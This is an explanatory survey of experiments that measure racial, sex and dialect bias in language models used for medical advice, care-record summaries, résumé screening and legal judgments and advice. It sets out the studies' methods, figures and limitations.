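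The link between writing style and protected groups is partly an assumption. The researchers used typos and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience with computers, but did not collect messages from either group. A small Llama model rewrote many messages and classified the answers. The researchers checked samples of its output, but some mistakes may remain. Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

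### Summaries of care records

Care workers also use language models to summarize long files. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this use for gender bias with real records from a London local authority, which described what 617 older people needed help with. Rickman had Llama 3 make a second version of each record with only the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length.

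Four models then summarized both versions. Llama 3 showed no significant difference by gender in tone, topics or word choice. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men's records were more negative in tone, focused more on physical and mental health and described problems more directly. In an example from *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, the summary of the man's record kept objective language about cognitive decline and the risk of fractures, while the summary of the woman's referred to emotional sensitivity and anxiety.

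The more negative summary may be more useful here, because local authorities allocate care according to need. If a summary understates a woman's dementia, she could get less help at home. Rickman did not test whether social workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. Some would go back to the full record, although summaries are meant to make that unnecessary.

Rickman also used the original records to test three programs that score the tone of a text. One gave different scores to the male and female versions before any model had summarized them, so Rickman dropped it. Using it might have led Rickman to attribute the program's bias to the summarizing models.

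### Predictions from records

Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng tested models on material from real patients, who differed in many ways besides race and sex. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B read hospital notes and predicted whether each patient would die within a year or return to the hospital within 90 days. The models also predicted whether people would meet an exercise goal, and diagnosed schizophrenia and bipolar disorder from conversations.

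The models consistently predicted worse outcomes for African American patients than for white patients. In one mortality result, a model was 8.2 percentage points less likely to predict a low risk of death for African Americans. Among patients who were actually at low risk, the share it correctly identified was 3.5 points lower for African Americans. Because the researchers had balanced the samples to make actual outcomes roughly equal across groups, true death rates are unlikely to explain the gap. The notes may still have differed in other ways, such as how sick the patients were or how their doctors wrote about them.

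A pessimistic prediction can help or harm a patient, depending on how the hospital uses it. A patient flagged as likely to be readmitted might get an extra visit from a nurse, but one predicted to have a poor chance of survival might be offered less aggressive treatment.

Many of the predictions were also too inaccurate to use for any patient. On readmission and the psychiatric tasks, they were barely better than random guessing. Llama 3 showed no racial gap on the psychiatric interviews because it diagnosed every participant with schizophrenia, including the healthy ones. Stating patients' race and sex in the prompt reduced the gap in GPT-4's predictions on most tasks but did not reliably help the other models.

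### Null results, other languages and newer systems

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. That proportion overstates how often medical advice is biased, because several of the studies tested something else, such as recommendation letters or the adjectives that Spanish models associate with women. The review's summary table also describes four studies as finding little or no bias, although the count of 22 leaves only two. One of the four found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. Omar and colleagues warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published, so similar findings may have gone unpublished.

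In one study in the review, by Valencia and colleagues, GPT models translated common questions and answers about kidney transplants from English into Spanish, with instructions to adapt them for Hispanic readers. The translations were more accurate and culturally sensitive than human ones. But translating a prepared answer is easier than answering a patient who writes in Spanish, because the medical content is already written.

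Tests in which people ask a chatbot health questions in another language better reflect what patients experience. *HealMed* tested nine languages and found that recent GPT models seldom refuse such questions. However, their answers can still leave out a warning. In the test of voting advice, omissions accounted for most of the gap between English and Spanish. A health test should therefore check whether the answer in each language contains the facts a patient needs, such as when to call an ambulance.

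Companies have replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Researchers have also begun to test products designed for patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined OpenAI's health chatbot with scenarios that included asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. For each scenario, it reports under-triage, meaning emergencies that the chatbot treated as less urgent than they were. Under-triage is easier to interpret than a difference in referral rates, because a patient who needs an ambulance is worse off if told to wait. Comparing under-triage across versions of the same patient would show whether one group faces more of this risk than another.

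## Controlled experiments on résumé screening

Researchers used paired résumés to study human recruiters long before they began testing language models with them. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, led to callbacks 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal (about 9.7% versus 6.5%).

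Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Their 2022 study still found an advantage for white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that this advantage was 1.6 points among applications to the same employer for the same occupation.

### A gap that changed direction

Gao and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 14 language models in place of the recruiters. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on offering a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared 48,048 pairs in which one applicant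 had a man's name and the other a woman's.

In the table, a positive gap favors white names or men, and a negative gap favors Black names or women. The callback rates and pair counts come from the race test.

| Model | Callback rate | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
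| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
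| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It gave both applicants the same answer in every other pair, so those pairs don't affect the gap, which is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%.

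The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain such a split. The test ignores pairs with two identical answers and looks only at the remaining 1,396. If neither set of names had an advantage, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 698 would favor each side. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the test statistic is

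(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is 509² divided by 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts of 871 and 904 give 0.58, well within the range of chance. The four pairs for one advertisement may resemble each other, so the researchers also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements. This put GPT-3.5-turbo's gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

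None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Seven favored Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and these gaps remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once. Gemini and Grok also favored Black names, but their gaps were not significant after the correction. The other four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favored men. Ten of the other 12 favored women, although Gemma's gap was not significant after the correction.

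A model with no overall gap between groups can still change its answers depending on the applicant's name. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes went in both directions almost equally, so neither group was worse off on average, but some applicants would have lost out because of their names.

The importance of a gap also depends on what share of applicants a model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, although it rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about 25%. Its 5.80-point gap favoring women means it accepted roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of about 0.79 and the only result in the experiment below the four-fifths threshold.

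Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they didn't compare any model before and after post-training. They also had only one model from 2023. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of that era, including GPT-3.5, on 120 real résumés. Across all seven, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. So a preference for women was not new in 2024, at least under some instructions. The evidence that newer models do not favor white names or men in yes-or-no screening is stronger than the evidence that older models generally did.

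### Why other experiments disagree

Some screening software ranks résumés with an embedding model instead of asking a chatbot for a decision. The model turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, and the software ranks the résumés by how closely their numbers match the job's, a method called retrieval. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated this method and found significant discrimination by race and sex in some systems, especially against Black men. Embedding models usually don't get the preference training that shapes a chatbot's answers, which may be one reason these results differ from those of Gao and colleagues.

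Other embedding models favor different groups. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four of them to rank résumés for 154 job advertisements, then looked at which group appeared most often in the top 10%. With a model from Cohere, that group was white women 48% of the time and Black men 4% of the time. With a model from Mistral, it was white men 73% of the time and white women 5% of the time.

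The same experiment suggests that many of the changes in rank have little to do with race or sex. When the researchers replaced the name on a top-five résumé with one from another group, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average. Using a different name from the same group had a similar effect. With the Mistral model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of résumés from the top five.

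Seshadri and colleagues also had six language models summarize the résumés, because recruiters may read a summary instead of the original. They compared summaries on measures such as tone and reading ease. Swapping a man's name for a woman's made almost no difference. Changing race produced significant differences in about 17% of tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the worst model, and fewer for the others. The study didn't test whether recruiters would reject more people after reading these summaries.

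The effect of a bias also depends on whether the model is asked to score applicants or to choose between them. Suppose a model rates two equally good applicants at 80.1 and 80.0 only because their names differ. The difference changes nothing if everyone above 70 gets an interview, but if the model has to choose one of the two, it picks the same applicant every time.

Models tend to show larger preferences when they must choose between candidates than when they rate each one separately. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman more often, but when they rated each CV separately, their ratings were close to equal.

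*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tested 20 models on decisions well beyond hiring. When choosing between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time if a separate field stated each person's sex, and 54.1% if only the names revealed it. For most models, race made no significant difference. The order of the two candidates had about as much effect as their sex, as the models chose the first one 57.2% of the time. When choosing whom to lay off, evict or blame, they picked the man 51.3% of the time.

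A model can favor different groups on different questions. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested favored women in hiring but offered them lower salaries than men. The overall pay gap was under 3%, and GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so the lower offers were not a trade-off for hiring more women.

Experiments also signal race in different ways. Gao and colleagues used distinctive first names and surnames. Seshadri and colleagues gave everyone the surname Williams and changed only the first name. When they added clubs, awards and volunteer work associated with each group, more résumés dropped out of the top ranks, especially when the change was from white to Black. A name can also suggest someone's age or social class, so its effect is not necessarily due to race.

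Most of these experiments leave out other protected groups. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found discrimination based on signs of disability and on graduation years, which can reveal age. Older workers are among those suing the software company Workday over its screening tools, but none of the name experiments above tests for age discrimination.

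### Separating bias from random variation

Ul Haq and colleagues tested two much newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. The models judged each CV on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and the researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 100. They then added one line to a CV, giving either a name or an explicit statement of sex, ethnicity or origin, and had the models score it again. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly for any group.

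However, the models' choices also varied when the CVs stayed the same. The researchers had the models score the original CVs seven times and used the average scores to make a reference shortlist of five for each job. A typical single run left out 30% of that shortlist for GPT-6 Luna and 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding demographic information removed 4% to 15% of the original top five for GPT-6.1 Sol, no more than an ordinary rerun would.

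That much variation can hide a small bias. The researchers also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV gave almost the same scores every time, so even small effects were statistically significant. The largest was 0.37 points out of 100. GPT-6 Luna's scores varied about eight times as much between runs, so the experiment could have missed a bias of that size. For an applicant, though, random variation probably matters more than a third of a point, because someone who misses the shortlist in one run might have made it in the next.

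### Whether a reversed gap is unfair

Gao and colleagues object to both the old gap and the new one, because a screener that favors either group does not treat people equally. Rozado calls equal treatment of this kind "individual fairness". The alternative, group fairness, can justify treating people differently if that makes outcomes more equal between groups.

Someone who takes the second view could point to the experiments on human recruiters. If recruiters still favor white names, software with a slight bias the other way may bring the final result closer to equality. They might add that an applicant who overcame more obstacles to build the same résumé could be the stronger candidate.

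One objection is that a white man who loses an interview because of his name gains nothing from the advantage that other recruiters give to other white men. A name is also a poor guide to who has faced obstacles, since the child of two surgeons may have a distinctively Black name. US employment law protects white and Black applicants alike.

The gaps in these experiments also don't look like a deliberate remedy. The racial gap ranges from zero to three points depending on the model, and an employer may not know that its software has one. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gaps may be an overcorrection for earlier bias. People who support corrective preferences would normally want someone to choose the size of the preference and be accountable for it, so an unnoticed side effect of training is hard for either supporters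 or opponents of such preferences to defend.

### Whether models choose the better applicant

A screener can treat every group equally and still judge résumés badly, so Castleman and colleagues tested whether models could recognize the better of two.

Past hiring decisions can be biased, so the researchers created pairs of résumés for which two rules determined the right answer. If one applicant has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more, a screener should prefer that applicant. If both have the same relevant qualifications, the screener should favor neither. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions and had Claude and Gemini models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. The models then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. For the equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and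 added signs of race and sex.

Each screener could choose either applicant or decline to choose. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener chose the better applicant. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which the screener declined to choose. The ranges in the table cover the résumés written by Claude and those written by Gemini. The last column is for software engineering jobs.

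| Model | Chose better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose better applicant, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

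The two Llama models tended to make opposite errors. The larger one often declined to choose even when one applicant was clearly better, and this accounted for 94% of its errors on unequal pairs. The smaller one almost always chose someone, and 65% of its errors were choices of the weaker applicant. Declining to choose does less harm if a person then reads both résumés, but many employers want a ranking, and their software may not allow a tie.

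When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the models chose white men least often. This disadvantage varied by job and was weaker or reversed for a German-speaking sales position. GPT-5 showed almost no preference. When one applicant was better qualified, the models made mistakes at similar rates for every group. This suggests that race and sex acted mainly as tie-breakers, which still matters when hundreds of similar people apply for a few interviews.

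These scores probably overstate how well the models would do with real applicants, who rarely differ by exactly one qualification. On anonymized résumés from a Reddit forum, criterion validity fell by an average of nine percentage points. Ul Haq and colleagues got much weaker results on 1,759 résumé-job pairs, each labeled as a fit or not. GPT-6 Luna would score a random suitable pair above a random unsuitable one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well, and it rejected 54% of the suitable applicants at the cutoff the researchers chose for it. Some of the labels may be wrong, which would make any screener look worse.

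Presentation can also outweigh qualifications. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 imaginary applicants, then changed the wording or layout while keeping the facts the same. With six small open-weight models, this changed the result of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two applicants, including ties that became preferences and wrong choices that became right. The experiment did not compare protected groups, but sensitivity to presentation could lead to disparate impact. If members of one group are less likely to have a professional template or help with their writing, a screener that responds to polish could put them at a disadvantage even when their résumés don't reveal which group they belong to.

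### Bias scores and who gets selected

Many audits measure bias by comparing two groups' average scores, which can miss a gap in who gets an interview. Suppose a screener gives four applicants from group A scores of 81, 81, 81 and 17, and four from group B scores of 80, 80, 80 and 20. Both groups average 65, but if the employer interviews the top three applicants, all of them come from group A.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how common this problem is. They had ten open-weight models score résumés for four jobs, then simulated selecting a fixed number of people from pools of eight. They then calculated the correlation between several bias scores and the gap in selection rates, where 1 would mean that a bias score predicted the gap perfectly and 0 that it did not predict it at all.

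The correlation for the difference in average scores was only 0.13. Two other common measures, which compare the whole distribution of scores, did no better, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.09. An employer that used these measures to find the fairest model could have chosen one of the most biased. Cyberey and colleagues criticize several earlier hiring audits for relying on average gaps, including a 2024 study by Johann Gaebler and others.

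They recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. To calculate it, an auditor compares every member of group A with every member of group B, then subtracts the share of comparisons that B wins from the share that A wins. In the example above, A's three strong applicants beat all four members of B, and A's weakest applicant loses to all four. A wins 12 of 16 comparisons and loses 4, so the result is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. In the experiment, this measure correlated at 0.86 with the gap in selection rates.

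That isn't surprising, since ranks determine who gets selected. The measure can still miss a gap that exists only at the very top of a ranking. An auditor who knows how many people an employer will interview can avoid this problem by simulating the selection and comparing the results. Average scores also worked well in a second task, grading essays, with a correlation of 0.89. The essay scores were spread fairly evenly, while the résumé scores were bunched together with a few extreme values.

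### People who follow biased recommendations

Having a person make the final decision, as employers often say they do, protects applicants only if that person notices and corrects the software's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this, with 528 participants who completed 1,526 usable rounds of résumé screening.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were equally qualified. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded rounds in which someone chose him, so in every remaining round the participant had chosen two men from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers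 had made these recommendations neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

The table shows how often participants chose both white men for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager. The last two columns convert this into the chance that each qualified man got an interview.

| Recommendations | Rounds in which both white men were chosen | Chance for a white man | Chance for another man |
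|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Neutral | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| Moderately favored white men | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Severely favored white men | 90% | 95% | 55% |
| Moderately favored other men | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| Severely favored other men | 9% | 55% | 95% |

Without recommendations, participants treated the groups almost equally. With moderate bias, set at a level based on simulations with real embedding models, they favored white men about as often as the recommendations did. This produced an impact ratio of about 0.71, even though a person made every decision. With severe bias, participants resisted slightly but still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

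Participants who doubted the software were only partly protected from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias against white men still cut the chance of choosing both white male candidates for a high-status job by 45 percentage points. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring did not noticeably change the results.

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening. In some comparisons, this group was about 13 percentage points more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could add such tests to their training. This result is weak support for that suggestion, since none of the direct comparisons between the two groups was statistically significant.

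The experiment may exaggerate how easily recruiters follow software. Participants were paid volunteers from an online panel who had no stake in whom the company hired. The four main applicants were also equally qualified, so following the recommendation never meant choosing someone worse. A recruiter might be more willing to overrule the software if it ranked a clearly weaker applicant first.

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) found that some models reduced bias in the choices people made with their help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared recruiters, matching software and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform, and concluded that human oversight is important for reducing bias. Recruiters on such a platform can search for more candidates, whereas participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could choose only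 from the five résumés they were shown.

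## Controlled experiments on legal judgments, legal advice and translation

Lawyers use language models to search case law and draft documents, and some police departments use them to write reports from body-camera recordings. People who cannot afford a lawyer ask chatbots about evictions, debts and divorces. Courts and legal aid offices use machine translation for witness statements, court forms and conversations at help desks, according to a Stanford Law School account of research by Cristina Llop. Courts in a few countries, including China, have tried software that helps judges prepare decisions.

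The best-known experiment on language models and law involved none of these uses. It had models convict and sentence imaginary defendants.

### Verdicts based on dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used tweets in African American English paired with translations into standard American English; for example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They also used unpaired tweets in each variety, because people who speak differently often write about different things.

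In one test, the defendant was charged with an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was one of these texts. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In another test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. They chose death for 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English, so the rate was about a fifth higher for the first group.

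The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the words "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for how likely each word was with no statement from the defendant. A "conviction" means only that the statement moved the model toward "convicted" from that baseline. The percentages are therefore not realistic conviction rates, and the gap between the dialects is more informative than either rate.

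Swearing may explain part of the gap, since Harvey and colleagues found that the translators of these tweets had removed some of the swearing. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against nonstandard text could account for the stereotypes behind the verdicts, and that single features such as "ain't" or "finna" were enough to evoke them. But they ran these checks on adjectives such as "lazy" and did not repeat them for convictions.

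### Open statements about race

When a prompt named Black people directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them most strongly with positive adjectives such as "brilliant", but the models' strongest associations were all negative when the prompt contained only a text in African American English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether human ratings in post-training had caused this split by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on such ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table shows how favorable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

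| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the race | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers and raters recognize and remove open racism but seldom notice prejudice about dialect. Commonly used rating datasets also contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two varieties equally. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on such examples.

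### Dialect judgments by newer models

Researchers have since repeated the character judgments on newer models, but apparently not the verdicts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both varieties. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

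| Judgment | Average change (points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap, in formality, is also the easiest to defend, because many readers would call "gon'" informal in an email from either a Black or a white writer. Informality does little to justify the gaps in perceived intelligence and anger, since both versions had the same content. In a separate test with names, the same models called people with Black names hireable three points more often than people with white names. Models from 2025 therefore still respond differently to open and indirect signs of race, at least in hiring. Törnberg's dialect texts were invented, with dialect features added systematically,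 so real speech might produce smaller or larger gaps.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate paired tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and aggression. The models rated the African American English tweets more negatively, and the difference grew when they saw both versions of a tweet together. If the same happened in legal work, it would matter most when a tool compares two people's accounts.

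Kondapally and colleagues found that labeling the dialect made the bias worse, while Hofmann and colleagues found that open references to race produced favorable answers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people in general and Kondapally and colleagues attached a label to a particular tweet. A model can describe a group favorably and still rate a text low when it associates the writer with that group.

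The prejudice extends beyond American dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open-weight models on judgments about housing. All ten linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which is used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English when the models judged prospective tenants, but worse when they judged prospective roommates. Nationality alone can't explain the difference between the two Nigerian varieties, so their social status probably matters too. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian texts, which two native speakers then checked.

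### Sentences for defendants who differ in one detail

Stereotypes are less useful to a model when it is given a whole case file. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested sentencing with full files from 1,100 Chinese criminal cases. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases in which a detail could be legally relevant, such as occupation in a bribery case. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions.

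The researchers compared each case with altered versions of itself, so differences between crimes could not affect the result. They tested 96 changes on each model. About five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis had significantly more than that. Demographic details had significant effects more often than other details. The defendant's wealth mattered in 10 of 13 models.

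When a defendant's sex had a significant effect, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. They tended to give longer sentences to defendants registered in rural areas when household registration had a significant effect. Earlier research had found the same patterns among human judges. Models whose sentences were closer to those judges had actually imposed also tended to show more bias, perhaps because a model that learns to predict judges' decisions also learns their prejudices.

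These models would be poor sentencing aids even without the bias, because they missed the real sentence by about 65 months on average. The main results are counts of significant effects, not the extra months a defendant would serve, so they are better evidence that bias is common than that it is large. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason step by step. Newer models were no fairer than older ones, but the experiment predates the strongest models of 2026.

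### From test verdicts to legal work

The main objection to the dialect experiment is that no court asks a chatbot to convict someone from a few lines of text. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately left out all other evidence because it would have obscured the effect of dialect. In a real trial, a fingerprint or an alibi could easily outweigh that effect. Hu and colleagues partly answer this objection, since the models they tested had the full case facts and still gave different sentences. However, their study varied stated traits rather than dialect.

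A model can affect a case without reaching a verdict. If it associates a dialect with anger, it might describe a calm suspect as hostile in a draft police report. It might also leave a mitigating detail out of a summary, or rate one witness as less believable than another.

The trait ratings come closest to testing credibility, but calling a tweet angry is different from deciding whether testimony is true. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which human listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when he gave an alibi in African American English than in standard English. Models may not copy every human bias. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models showed less of a halo effect than people, meaning that one good quality had less influence on their other judgments, but they were more prone to see victims as especially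 virtuous. The experiment did not compare protected groups.

Many legal rules depend on judgments of what is reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human respondents on questions such as how long a defendant should wait for trial. The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with more education than to those of other respondents. The differences were modest, and the models' answers to a particular question rarely aligned strongly with those of one group.

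None of these experiments tested summaries of legal files, though Rickman's test of care records suggests the risk is real for some models. The evidence on law is thinner than that on medicine or hiring. Medical researchers have compared models' advice with clinicians' answers, and Wilson and colleagues measured how far people follow biased hiring recommendations. Comparable legal experiments would use real statements from suspects and witnesses alongside the other evidence, and have judges or officials decide with and without the model's help.

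### Advice to people without lawyers

Advice is easier to test realistically, because people already ask chatbots legal questions. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same legal questions to the end of each of 8,011 real chatbot conversations by 1,396 people. One question was whether an employee could refuse to let an employer track their phone. They then measured how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to give the answer that favored the user.

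Llama 3 favored women and nonbinary people over men. Qwen3 favored Black users over white ones but was less favorable to people of mixed ethnicity. Across all identities, the two models tended to lean in opposite directions (correlation −0.52), so there is no general rule about who gets the better answer. The average shifts by sex and ethnicity were small, roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which is enough to move a 50% chance of a favorable answer to about 52%.

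Even this may overstate the effect on ordinary questions, because Kearney and colleagues selected the legal questions on which each model was least certain. The conversations in their study also differed in topic, and some users may have stated their identity, so writing style was not necessarily the cause. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results are weak evidence of how the models treat Black Americans.

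A favorable answer can also be wrong, and the researchers did not score accuracy. An employee who is told that she may refuse tracking could lose her job if the law does not allow her to refuse. The result for government benefits is easier to interpret because the question contained all the relevant facts and gender was not one of them. Both models were less likely to tell women and nonbinary people that they qualified. Someone who is wrongly told that she is ineligible may never apply.

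*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models' advice about a Czech divorce by having them estimate how much of the children's time each parent should get. In each version of the case, one parent had a problem such as depression, heavy drinking or violence toward the other parent. The researchers called the parents Adam and Eve in half of the runs and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the rest. The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem.

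| Model | Adam | Eve | Gap | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 | 31.7% | 34.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 | 27.3% | 30.2% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 4.0 | 32.8% | 31.8% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 | 38.5% | 41.6% | 3.0 |

The neutral labels matter because the parents' circumstances also differed. Parent 2 had taken parental leave and earned less, which could count in that parent's favor or suggest that the parent was a woman. Llama's gap was the same with and without names, so the names seem to have made no difference on average. Claude's gap was much wider with names.

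Some of Claude's answers are hard to believe. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, Claude gave her 67% of their time on average, compared with 8% for Adam and 3% for either unnamed parent. Her results varied greatly between runs. Claude may sometimes have reported the other parent's share by mistake, which would inflate the gap. Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and did not test for statistical significance.

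People can also disagree about what a fair answer would be. Czech law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024. A father who wants to know his likely result might prefer an accurate forecast to a neutral one. But if he gives up a good claim because a chatbot told him that fathers lose, the forecast helps preserve the pattern.

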